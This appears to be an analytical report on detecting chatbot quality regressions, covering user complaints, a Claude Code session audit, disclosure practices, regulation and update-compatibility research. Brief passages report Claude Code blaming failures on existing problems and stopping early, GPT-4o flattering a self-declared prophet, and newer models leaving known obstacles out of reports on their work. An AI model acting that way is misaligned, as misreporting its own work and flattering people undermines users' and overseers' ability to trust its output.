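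Suppose a chatbot gets 90 percent of questions right, and a million people each ask it ten questions in a week. The average user sees one error. The chance of exactly *k* errors in ten answers is C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* answers out of ten. Adding up the chances for four or more errors gives 1.28 percent, so about 12,800 people see at least four wrong answers. If one in a hundred of them posts about it, there will be about 128 accurate reports of at least four wrong answers in ten, even though the chatbot has not changed since the week before.

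If the error rate doubled from 10 to 20 percent, about 121,000 people would see four or more errors, over nine times as many as before. A company that counts complaints every week could notice the increase, but someone who reads five angry posts could not, because they could find at least five in either week.

The number of complaints also depends on the number of users. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by April 2026, with many new users. Even if Claude had stayed the same, more users would have gotten bad answers by chance.

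### Why an unchanged chatbot can seem to get worse

Random errors explain why some users are unhappy at any given time, but not why they think the chatbot used to be better. One possible reason is that the novelty wears off, which is how Willison explained the 2023 complaints about GPT-4.

Luck can produce the same impression. In the example, about 35 percent of users get ten right answers in their first week. Of those, 65 percent will do worse in their second week even if the chatbot hasn't changed. People who had a bad first week may give up, so the users who stay long enough to compare weeks tend to be those who started lucky.

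Users may also move on to harder tasks once they trust a chatbot with easy ones. If it gets 95 percent of easy questions right and 60 percent of hard ones, a user who raises the share of hard questions from one in five to two in five will see accuracy fall from 88 to 81 percent.

Complaints also spread. Someone who reads that a chatbot has declined may start to count errors they used to ignore, and a post that only repeats other posts adds no more evidence than Goldman's blind follower. The same is true of advice on fixing a supposedly lazy model. *Bartleby, the Large Language Model*, a MetaFilter discussion thread, includes the tip that telling the chatbot you have no fingers seems to lengthen its answers. A commenter compared such tricks to a relative's former ritual of installing all software three times to "make sure it sticks".

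Users can correctly notice that a chatbot has changed but be mistaken about what changed or why. The people who complained about GPT-4 were not necessarily wrong, since the 2023 tests showed that an update had broken some working prompts. But the tests did not show that OpenAI had weakened the model to save money.

### An audit of 6,852 sessions

The complaints about Claude Code came with much better records. According to VibeCodeHQ's unsigned blog post *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Stella Laurenzo filed a public bug report on April 2, 2026, three weeks before Anthropic explained the decline. Laurenzo is a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. Her collaborator Ben Vanik posted the analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026).

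The audit covers 6,852 sessions between January 30 and April 1. They contain 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which Claude reads or edits a file or runs a command. Vanik had Claude analyze the logs and write the text.

Its main measure is how many files Claude read for each edit it made, since a programmer who hasn't read the surrounding code is more likely to break it. The average fell from 6.6 in the first two weeks to 2.0 in mid-March. The share of edits made to files Claude had not recently read rose from 6 to 34 percent. Over the same period, user interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls.

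These changes are too large to be chance, but a change in the user's work might explain them. Based on the percentages, the first two weeks contained only about 1,160 edits, or about 80 a day, compared with about 930 a day in mid-March. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. By early March the user was running five to ten or more at a time, across ten projects. The audit mentions this growth in its discussion of costs, but it doesn't compare similar tasks before and after.

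Some of the other measures are weaker. Vanik wrote a script that caught Claude when it tried to stop early or blame a failure on existing problems. The script caught 173 such cases after March 8 and none before, but he had built it in response to the trouble, so the zero means little unless he also ran it over the older logs. The audit's summary lists six occasions before March 8, and 13 afterwards, when the user had to correct Claude for blaming existing problems. It also counts Claude's admissions of careless work, but these followed a user's correction, and a sycophantic model may agree with a correction whether or not it is fair.

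### What Anthropic's account confirmed

The table sets the audit's weekly figures beside the changes that Anthropic or its staff have dated.

| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Known change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 26 (logs from January 30) | 21.8 | |
| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking, February 9 |
| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | Lower default effort, March 4 |
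| March 9 | 2.2 | |
| March 16 | 1.7 | |
| March 23 | 2.0 | Deleted reasoning, March 26 |
| March 30 | 1.6 | |

Anthropic's report confirmed that Claude Code had become worse in March, and the symptoms it described resemble those in the audit. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reached a similar conclusion but noted that the report did not verify every claim. Willison, who had doubted the complaints about GPT-4, wrote of Anthropic's report that the complaints about Claude Code were "grounded in real problems".

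But about two thirds of the decline after the week of February 2 had happened by the last week of February, before any of the three changes in Anthropic's report. The steepest drop came earlier, during the two weeks that the audit treats as healthy. Either something else had changed or the measure depends heavily on the kind of work.

One possible cause is adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how much to reason about each step. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied to the audit on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and said adaptive thinking became the default on February 9 with the launch of Opus 4.6. If the earliest sessions used an older model, the healthy period also includes data from two models.

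In another comment, Cherny described five transcripts from a user who had already set the effort to high. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested turning it off. One user who tried this reported a huge improvement, while another still got poor results. Anthropic's later report doesn't mention the problem.

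The audit blamed a different change, arguing that quality fell as Claude Code stopped showing the model's reasoning in early March. Cherny replied that this affected only the display, and the audit's own estimates support him. By those estimates, the typical block of reasoning was about 2,200 characters long in early February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March and 600 once all of it was hidden. The large drop came before the reasoning disappeared, and there was no further drop afterwards.

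The evidence that Anthropic rationed reasoning at busy times is weaker still. The audit found that after March 8, the hour with the most reasoning had 8.8 times as much as the hour with the least, up from 2.6 times before. But the top hour had only 13 samples. Without that hour and another with 50 samples, the ratio is 2.6, the same as before March 8. Anthropic has denied reducing quality to cope with demand.

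Early denials were weak evidence that nothing was wrong, however. VibeCodeHQ reports that Cherny, asked whether he knew of any internal change that could have caused the decline, said there was none. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning was active at the time. A company that has not yet found a fault will sincerely deny it, so such a denial should barely change a user's estimate of whether something is wrong. Some users later told Fortune (2026) that they had felt "gaslit".

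### The swearing reports of August 2026

In August 2026, ChatGPT used the f-word to describe a character's actions during a chat with Graham Barlow about an anime series. Barlow had written "God damn" but nothing stronger. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, he says colleagues had noticed the same thing and a quick search turned up two Reddit threads about it.

An unprompted swear word can be much stronger evidence of a change than a wrong answer. Suppose the old version swore unprompted in one conversation in 10,000 and a changed version would do so in one in 100. A user who thought there was a 10 percent chance of a change should raise that to about 92 percent after one such conversation. In the earlier example, a single wrong answer raised it only to 18 percent.

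The Reddit threads are weaker evidence than they seem. If the old version swore in one in 10,000 conversations, ten million conversations would produce about 1,000 surprised users, more than enough to fill two threads. Reports from Barlow's colleagues are better evidence because the group formed through work rather than because of the swearing, though his question may have prompted some of them to remember it.

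There are several possible explanations for the reports that ChatGPT had started swearing. Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (2026) notes that they coincided with free users' move to GPT-5.6 Luna, but adds that OpenAI had not confirmed a connection. Phonandroid's *ChatGPT est de plus en plus grossier* suggests that ChatGPT was copying its users. OpenAI's Model Spec, updated on August 18, tells models to avoid swearing by default but lets them infer from context that a user wouldn't mind. Updating the document does not retrain a model, so the date of the update is weak evidence that the model changed then.

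Some users also thought that ChatGPT was copying them. Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift* describes Alexis Boger, who swears a lot in her own messages and got a recipe suggestion for "big ass kolaches". A model can copy its users without an update. Desmarais (2026) describes a study, reported that April, in which ChatGPT 4.0 responded to escalating arguments and eventually produced insults and profanity. But users' habits don't all change in the same week, so if the increase was real and sudden, the model or its instructions had probably become quicker to copy users.

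The analysis firm Vals later found that models trained after July 2026 swore more than earlier ones, according to TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026). Almost all the swearing was in the models' reasoning, which users rarely see, and 88 of the 102 models never swore. The ChatGPT reports therefore remain unexplained, though their timing makes a real change more likely than not.

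### Changes that few people report

Users easily notice when a chatbot starts swearing, but many harmful changes are harder to notice. For example, if a server fault garbled 1 percent of a million answers and nine in ten of the people affected noticed, there would be 9,000 potential complaints. An update that made 5 percent of the answers subtly wrong would affect five times as many people, but would lead to only 1,000 potential complaints if one in 50 of them noticed.

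Flattery may be even less likely to cause complaints, because the people it misleads often enjoy it. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o did provoke an outcry, but its worst answers were absurd. Fortune described a screenshot in which the chatbot warmly encouraged a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet". The milder March version was popular. Two versions of one model are too few to establish how complaint rates differ.

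Faults can also go unreported when nobody reads the answers. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said that drops in quality are obvious in interactive use but stay hidden in an automated process until "3 tasks downstream".

### What makes a complaint useful

Anthropic credited its repairs to people who had used the program's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. Cherny needed only five transcripts to identify the turns without reasoning, and could not have found them from posts saying that Claude felt worse, however many posts there were.

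A complaint is also more useful if the user noticed the problem before hearing of a possible cause. One programmer told Cherny that they had not known about the lower default effort until the quality of the output "nosedived". Suggestion probably doesn't explain that complaint, though people can misremember the order of events. Tessl (2026) quotes a Reddit user who said that Claude Code had declined within about a week, with no changes at the user's end. A sudden decline like this is less likely to be the novelty wearing off, and it gives investigators a date to compare with their records of changes.

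Logs are most useful when they show the same task run before and after that date. The audit had an unusually large set of logs but no repeated tasks. Rerunning a few dozen of the January tasks in March would have shown much more clearly how much of the decline came from Claude rather than the new work.

People who can't judge a chatbot's answers can't supply this kind of evidence about its accuracy. They can still notice a change in tone, and an update that changes the tone may change the answers in other ways too. If ChatGPT suddenly starts to swear, a free user has good reason to suspect that a different model is now answering their tax questions, though the swearing doesn't show whether those answers are still right.

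## What companies disclose about versions and updates

Developers can usually find out which model version they are using and often keep it for a while. People who use the chat app get less information and have very little control over which version they use. A free user who suspects that a different model is now answering their tax questions can check what the company has published.

### What developers can pin and app users can choose

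The table compares five companies. The rows for OpenAI and Anthropic describe 2026, while those for Google, xAI and DeepSeek (a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights) describe their documentation and apps in late 2025.

| Company | What stays fixed for developers | Names that move | What app users can choose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Dated snapshots | chat-latest, and undated names such as gpt-4o | On paid plans, a model and an effort level |
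| Anthropic | Names since the 4.6 generation, and older dated names | Older undated names, such as claude-sonnet-4-5 | A model |
| Google | Names that Google calls stable | Names ending in "latest" | A mode, such as Fast or Thinking |
| xAI | Dated names | Undated names, and names ending in "latest" | A mode, such as Fast or Expert |
| DeepSeek | Weights that anyone can download | deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner | Reasoning on or off |

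OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to alter a model snapshot, while Google told developers only that its stable models usually don't change. Google also promised two weeks' notice by email before switching a "latest" name to a new model. Downloading a DeepSeek model gives the firmest guarantee, because the company can't alter a file on someone else's computer. But DeepSeek switched both of its API's general model names to the new version at every major release, so its API customers got each one automatically.

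None of the five apps offered a menu of dated versions. Claude's menu comes closest, because a name such as Sonnet 4.6 refers to a single set of weights on the API. The app's instructions and tools can still change while the weights stay the same.

App users may also get less warning than developers before a model is removed. OpenAI gave developers about three months' notice before it shut down two of its chat aliases in August 2026. When it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna that September, BusinessToday's *OpenAI expands GPT 6 lineup with Sol and Luna models* linked to news that OpenAI would remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on October 14, about three weeks later.

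Anthropic has published dated copies of the main system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, so readers can compare the wording before and after a change. It leaves out the instructions for tools. xAI also publishes Grok's prompts, but its public copy was out of date when Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec but doesn't routinely publish ChatGPT's current system prompt.

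### Three versions of GPT-6 Luna

Developers could use GPT-6 Luna from September 2026, before it reached ordinary conversations in ChatGPT, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026). OpenAI's safety report *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated October 7, covers the updated version that OpenAI released to free accounts that week. On October 29, OpenAI replaced that version with a third. OpenAI released all three versions under the same name in less than six weeks.

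The October 29 update made free ChatGPT's answers shorter and less flattering. Plus and Pro subscribers get the new version only after they use up their GPT-6 messages, as Infobae (2026) reported. On the day of the update, OpenAI reported in an addendum to the model's system card that the new version makes more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of its measures. The error rates are still lower than those of GPT-5.6 Luna, which free users had from August.

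The addendum also gives scores on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, and on OpenAI's test of mental health conversations. The table adds GPT-5.6 Luna's scores from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the August update. Higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-6 Luna, October 7 | GPT-6 Luna, October 29 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | 53.3 | 50.4 | 48.2 |
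| HealthBench Hard | 28.7 | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.8 | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 44.1 | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | Not given | 51.73 | 48.68 |

On the main HealthBench test, the free model's score fell twice in three months. The second fall is better established because both October scores come from the same document, while OpenAI may have changed its test settings between August and October. In September, it corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores because of a misconfiguration.

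The drop on MentalHealthBench is probably real. Infobae gives a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new version. If the old version had a similar standard error, a difference of three points or more would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time.

Shorter answers explain only part of the decline on HealthBench. The average answer shrank from 3,361 to 2,970 characters, about 12 percent. Longer answers have more chances to earn points, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. In August it deducted 2.99 points from the HealthBench score for every 500 characters above 2,000. If it used the same formula in October and the reported lengths are for the main test, the unadjusted score fell from about 58.5 to 54.0. The adjustment removes about half of that fall, leaving a decline of 2.2 points.

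The error measures allow a similar check. In August OpenAI used three sets of prompts: conversations that depended heavily on facts, conversations in which users had reported an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. For each set it measured the share of claims that were wrong and the share of answers with at least one wrong claim. These six measures are probably the same as those in October.

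If so, the update did more than remove padding. Cutting correct but unnecessary sentences adds no mistakes, so it would raise the share of claims that are wrong but not the share of answers that contain a mistake. Both shares went up. Shorter answers should contain fewer mistakes. If each answer makes 20 claims and each claim has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, 18.2 percent of answers will contain an error. With 12 percent fewer claims, the figure is 16.2 percent. The error rate per claim would have to increase by about 14 percent for the figure to rise above 18.2 percent.

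OpenAI shows the error rates only in a chart. The prompts are also deliberately difficult, so the rates don't show how often a typical answer is wrong. Free users can still tell which way to revise an earlier impression of ChatGPT's accuracy. They should expect somewhat fewer factual errors now than from GPT-5.6 Luna in September, but more than in mid-October.

Most free users probably never learned this. Infobae cites the release notes for the plans affected and the addendum for the errors, and it mentions no notice inside ChatGPT. It also reports criticism from Mixed, a website that covers AI, that OpenAI's note gave no sample conversations or comparative results for the reduction in flattery. Someone who read only the release notes could reasonably have assumed that the shorter answers were at least as accurate. Users who read nothing about the change would have kept trusting a record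 that was mostly out of date. For someone who used free ChatGPT evenly from August 6 to November 6, only about 9 percent of the answers would have come from the current version.

### Whether release notes say what got worse

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li), which tried repeated testing on Claude, points out that providers' release notes describe general improvements but rarely disclose regressions, the things a new version does worse. The table applies this criticism to five changes that OpenAI published notes for.

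| Change | Does the note name a decline? | What a lay reader could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025, GPT-4o update | No | Nothing |
| June 2025, o4-mini version withdrawn | Yes, more content flags | Very little |
| February 2026, Extended reasoning restored | Yes, lower effort for 25 days | Repeat important questions from that period |
| September 2026, image bug fixed | Yes, worse handling of pictures | Recheck answers about pictures |
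| October 2026, GPT-6 Luna update | Apparently only in the addendum | Check facts and health advice more carefully |

In these five entries, which are not a random sample, OpenAI was most specific about problems it had already fixed. An entry published after the fix helps people recheck old answers, but it can't warn them while they are using the worse version, when they most need a warning.

The safety reports contain more bad news than the announcements. In August 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT enables unlimited chats on free accounts and upgrades to newer models* reported OpenAI's claim that the updated GPT-5.6 Sol made 68 percent fewer errors. In the safety report, OpenAI disclosed a statistically significant decline in Sol's performance on a simulated test of conversations about self-harm. It had seen no such decline in tests with real users and promised to investigate the discrepancy.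 It also found that the new models performed about as well as the old one on prohibited content, except for gore.

The same report shows that free users gained less than the headline suggested. Sol, the paid model, cut factual errors by roughly 60 percent on all three sets of prompts. GPT-5.6 Luna, the free model, cut them by more than 60 percent on the high-stakes questions but by only about 30 percent on the other two sets.

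OpenAI has become quicker to publish such comparisons. On October 3, 2025, it updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. On October 27, more than three weeks later, it published safety results comparing the new version with the one from August 15. A year later, it published the comparison for GPT-6 Luna on the day of the update.

OpenAI has also become more open about regressions. It published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on November 17, 2026. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the card's opening summary, in which OpenAI acknowledges that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well before it adjusted them. They were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. thezvi approves of the plain wording but wants OpenAI to look harder for the reasons when scores fall.

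A lay reader would still struggle to use these documents. The October 7 report on GPT-6 Sol and Luna has more than 20 sections, on subjects from jailbreaks to broken search tools. The section on hallucinations is the most relevant to someone with a tax question, but it can't show whether the model still gets the rules on home offices right. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on GPT-6.1 Terra, followed on October 26, and the addendum on GPT-6 Luna came three days later. Someone who wanted to keep up would have had to work out which of the three reports applied to their plan, then read them, all in just over three weeks.

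### Published scores that change

System cards normally describe a model at launch. In 2025 OpenAI added a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of results that the company said it would update periodically (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*). Regular updates could help users of a model that changes while keeping the same name, if OpenAI keeps the old results next to the new ones.

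Published results can also change when the model has not. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra listed a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent, compared with 12.2 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that a few hours later the figures were 2 and 9.4 percent. OpenAI then restored the original figures. The temporary ones implied that Astra hallucinated 79 percent less often than Sol, rather than 66 percent less often.

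OpenAI handles corrections to its system cards better, because it lists them. On September 22, it recorded in Astra's card that it had revised the HealthBench scores to correct a misconfiguration. A developer who had relied on the earlier scores could find out why they had changed.

OpenAI noted in its August report that when it compares models, it tests the latest version of each older one, so the older model's scores may differ slightly from those published at launch. A table comparing GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.6 Luna therefore uses the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant. The scores for GPT-5.5 Instant may not describe the version used by someone who stopped using ChatGPT in May.

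### How outsiders rate disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores AI companies on 100 questions about what they publish. Its first edition, in 2023, awarded separate points for explaining how versions work, keeping a change log and having a policy on retiring models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers had revised the criteria. In 2025, IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14.

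These totals are a poor guide to what a company discloses about updates, because most of the questions concern other subjects, such as training data and computing power. xAI got its low score in the year it began publishing Grok's prompts, so a company can be open about one layer of a chatbot and secretive about most of the others. A company could also earn a point for its change log even if it never reported a decline there. Measuring disclosure of updates would require comparing the log's entries with the results of repeated tests, which would take far more work than checking that a log exists.

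### What the law requires after an update

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, so it is unclear whether an update such as the one to GPT-6 Luna would qualify. The report must include basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, and the largest companies must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. Companies don't have to report a decline in everyday accuracy, such as more mistakes about tax.

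The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date technical documentation, including evaluation results. They must give it to regulators on request and provide a separate set of information to companies that build on the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat further training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, so these duties continue from one update to the next. Another company that modifies the model generally takes on the developer's duties only if its own training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

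The document that the Act guarantees the public is a summary of the training data. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grades these summaries, and its *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) rates OpenAI's. As a document, the summary scored about 87 out of 100 for transparency and 66 for usefulness. The lab evaluated it on August 4, two days before free ChatGPT users got an updated version of the model. Even a perfect summary of training data wouldn't show them how the model's answers had changed.

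EU consumer law comes closer to what a chat user needs. A 2019 directive on digital content requires companies to inform consumers clearly when they change a digital service for reasons other than keeping it up to the agreed standard. If the change makes the service noticeably worse for consumers, the company must generally warn them in advance and let them end the contract. The directive predates chatbots of this kind, and it is uncertain whether a modest rise in factual errors would trigger its requirements.

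US rules for medical devices instead let the maker set limits before it changes anything. Since 2022, the law has let the maker of an AI device ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorize a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test each one, what results each must achieve and what risks it poses. The maker can then release changes that follow the plan without a new application. The FDA can also require updated labeling, and a notification if the device doesn't work as planned.

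A similar plan for a chatbot might allow its HealthBench score to fall by no more than one point. The October 29 version of GPT-6 Luna would have failed that condition, and OpenAI would have had to fix it or seek permission. The device rules generally don't apply to chatbots not sold for medical purposes, even though many people ask them about their health. Applying the rules to every update would slow repairs. A general chatbot also has far more uses than a device that reads heart scans, so its maker could not write a limit for each one.

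### The case for updating everyone at once

Companies have good reason not to let every user stay on a familiar version, because old versions can be dangerous. According to OpenAI, 65 to 80 percent fewer responses fell short of its standards after the October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant, on which it consulted more than 170 mental health experts. That is the company's own measurement, but Kirgis and colleagues also found an improvement between August and October. A user in a delusional spiral might well have preferred the August version, so offering a choice could have left the people most at risk with the less safe model.

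Security also gives companies a reason to support fewer versions. Once attackers find a jailbreak, they can use it against every copy of the model. A company that supports ten versions has to test and repair all ten, and repairing a pinned version would break the promise not to change it.

Old versions also cost money, because each one needs its own servers even if few people use it. New models are often cheaper to run. Help Net Security reports that at high effort, GPT-6 Luna scored 5.4 percentage points higher than its predecessor on AutomationBench, a test of office tasks, and cost 58 percent less per task. A company that serves hundreds of millions of free users has a strong reason to move them all to such a model.

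These are reasons to change the model, but they don't justify doing so without telling anyone. OpenAI could easily add a sentence to the app saying that a new version gives shorter answers and makes somewhat more factual errors. It might lose some goodwill by doing so, which could explain why companies put such facts in addenda.

The arguments also apply more strongly to some updates than to others. A fix that stops a chatbot from encouraging delusions should reach everyone quickly, but making answers 12 percent shorter is less urgent. The GPT-6 Luna update reduced flattery, which is arguably a safety fix, but it also changed the style of answers and made them less accurate. Free users could not get the reduction in flattery without the other changes.

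Companies could meet some of the objections about cost and security by keeping the previous version on their API for a limited time after each update, such as three months. Outside testers could then run the same questions on both versions and publish the differences. OpenAI did something like this in 2023, when it extended developers' access to the March version of GPT-4. Doing the same for GPT-6 Luna would have let independent testers measure the rise in errors that OpenAI showed only in a chart.

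### Testing by the companies that build on a model

Chishti and colleagues propose that businesses building products on someone else's model check each update themselves. First, a business writes a "production contract" that turns its product's needs into measurable rules. It then groups test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause and runs each prompt several times. A "compatibility gate" compares each group's results with the contract and holds the update for review if any group falls short.

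To clear the gate in one example, a programming assistant has to pass more than 95 percent of its database tests, format all its structured data correctly and produce no security violations. The gate scores each group of tests separately, so better database code can't hide a new security flaw.

In a small trial with Claude models, code for databases and logins stayed mostly stable from one model to the next, while strictly formatted output changed more. Given a prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the requested structure anyway, but three newer models returned an empty one. Opus 4.5 sometimes wrapped its output in extra material that a program might not be able to handle. Most of these differences were between models with different names, so the trial is better evidence that the tests can find incompatibilities than that silent updates cause them.

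The researchers set their thresholds by intuition and list calibration as an open problem. The problem is serious when there are few prompts. Suppose a model must pass more than 95 percent of a group of 25 prompts, each run once, so it can fail only one. An unchanged model that passes 97 percent of the time on average would fail the gate in about 17 percent of attempts. A worse model that passes only 90 percent of the time would get through in about 27 percent. More prompts would reduce both errors, but the business would have to pay to run them at every update.

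A business can hold back an update that fails its tests only if it has an older version to stay on. A dated snapshot lets it do this until the provider retires that snapshot. If the business uses chat-latest, the new model is already answering customers when the tests fail, and the business can only adjust its prompts, change its product or switch to another model.

People who can't judge the answers could still benefit, because someone else would check them. A tax-software company could employ accountants to write 345 questions about deductions, roughly the number needed to detect a five-point shift, and reject any update that did noticeably worse on them. Its customers would then have some reason to trust the new version as they did the old one. Someone who types the same question into free ChatGPT has only OpenAI's own tests to rely on, and in October 2026 OpenAI released the new GPT-6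 Luna even though those tests had shown more errors.

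## Experiments on how people respond when an AI system is updated

A business that tests updates will reject one that lowers accuracy. But an update that raises accuracy can also do harm if people have learned where the old version goes wrong and the new version goes wrong somewhere else. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* and describe the same work in a shorter workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*.

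The workshop paper gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will need to return to the hospital. The system is right 95 percent of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98 percent of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. She still trusts it on those patients, so some of them may get worse care even though the system is more accurate overall.

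### A more accurate assistant that lowered people's scores

The experiment was a game about an assembly line. Workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk decided whether boxes were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The researchers assigned the right answers at random, so players could not learn to judge the boxes themselves. They could learn only which boxes Marvin got wrong, such as those that were both blue and square.

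For each box, players could accept Marvin's advice or choose "compute", which stood for doing the work themselves. Computing always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, and accepting bad advice cost 16. The game showed the result after every box.

Marvin was right 80 percent of the time at first. At that rate, a player who accepted everything would break even on average, because four gains of 4 cents cancel one loss of 16. A player who had learned the pattern and computed only the blue squares would earn 3.2 cents a box.

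Halfway through the 150 boxes, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent. In one group, the update added no new mistakes. For example, Marvin might now be wrong only about blue squares that were also small. In another group, Marvin began to make mistakes on boxes it had judged correctly before. In a third group, Marvin became more accurate but kept the same pattern of mistakes.

Players did better with the update that added no new mistakes than with no update. When the update added new mistakes, they did worse than with no update, even though Marvin had become more accurate. Their scores dropped after that update, then leveled off as they learned the new pattern. The workshop paper graphs these results but doesn't give the number of players or a significance test, so it is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

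This can happen because of the payoffs. Suppose Marvin was right about 80 of 100 boxes before the update and 85 after it, but ten boxes went from right to wrong. A player who still follows the old pattern accepts advice on the same 80 boxes, but the advice is now right on only 70 of them, so the player's earnings fall from $3.20 to $1.20. A player who never learned the pattern and accepted all the advice would go from earning nothing to earning $1.00.

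The update therefore hurts the player who had learned more. A chatbot user who trusts every answer equally is like the other player and benefits from any rise in overall accuracy. Someone who relies on ChatGPT for income tax but double-checks its answers about pensions is like the player who had learned more, and could lose from the same update.

### How many right answers survive an update

Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

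compatibility score = cases both versions got right / cases the old version got right

In the example, the old version got 80 boxes right and the new one gets 70 of those right, so the score is 70/80, or 87.5 percent. An update with no negative flips would score 100 percent. For a chatbot, the score is the chance that the new version would still correctly answer a question if the user had confirmed the old version's answer. GPT-4's score on the 2023 medical exam was about 91 to 95 percent.

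A score of 87.5 percent is only slightly higher than it would be if the two versions' mistakes were unrelated. In that case, the new version would correctly answer about 85 percent of the questions the old version got right, the same as its accuracy on all other questions. Knowing that the old version had answered a particular question correctly would therefore barely change how much to trust the new answer.

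Papers differ in how they calculate the rate of negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the number of negative flips by all cases, which gives 10 percent here. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide it by the cases the old version got right, which gives 12.5 percent. This second rate equals 100 percent minus the compatibility score.

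Ordinary training can produce low compatibility scores. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 200 examples, then trained new ones on 5,000. The classifiers predicted whether a convict would reoffend, whether a borrower would default and whether a patient would die in the hospital. In all six comparisons, the new classifier ranked cases by risk better than the old one, but the compatibility scores were only 40 to 76 percent.

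A classifier can rank cases better without getting more of them right. With the lowest score, 40 percent, the new classifier could have been right more often overall only if the old one had been right less than 62.5 percent of the time. Increasing the training data 25-fold is also an unusually large change, so these scores are a poor guide to what a routine chatbot update would do.

### Training a model to keep its right answers

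Training normally penalizes a model for each mistake regardless of what the previous version did. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty for mistakes on cases that the old version got right:

total penalty = penalty for all mistakes + λ × penalty for new mistakes

The developer chooses λ. At zero, training works as usual. At one, a new mistake counts twice as much as an old one.

The simplified example below shows the trade-off. Each mistake deducts one point, and both possible updates replace a version that judged 80 of 100 boxes correctly.

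| Possible update (invented example) | Right | Negative flips | Penalty, λ = 0 | Penalty, λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 85 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| B | 84 | 2 | 16 | 18 |

Ordinary training selects A, while training with λ = 1 selects B, which has one fewer correct answer but eight fewer negative flips. In Marvin's game, a player who still followed the old pattern would earn $2.80 with B and $1.20 with A. The actual method uses a smoother penalty that also depends on how confident the model was.

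In the three prediction tasks, the team could raise the compatibility score somewhat with little loss of performance, but raising it much higher led to a larger loss. Training the new classifier to imitate the old one's confidence worked less well, because the new classifier also copied the old one's weaknesses.

A company could instead explain the changes to users and let them adjust. Bansal and colleagues doubt that this would always be practical, because updates may come too often, change too much at once or be impossible to summarize in a way people can understand.

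### Negative flips in language models

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to language models. Developers often add an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for one task, to a general model. When they replace the general model, they have to retrain the adapter, and some previously correct answers become wrong even if the training procedure stays the same.

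The team's method trains the new adapter a second time. Training keeps the adapter close to the new model when it predicts the correct next token, and pulls it toward the old model, which may have predicted the right one, when it doesn't. This cut negative flips by up to 40 percent, for example on a language understanding test after the move from Llama 1 to Llama 2, so about six in ten remained even in the best case.

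Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that developers should care about wrong answers that change into different wrong answers. Users may have found ways to cope with a familiar mistake, such as always correcting the same misread date. The compatibility score does not count these changes because the old answer was already wrong.

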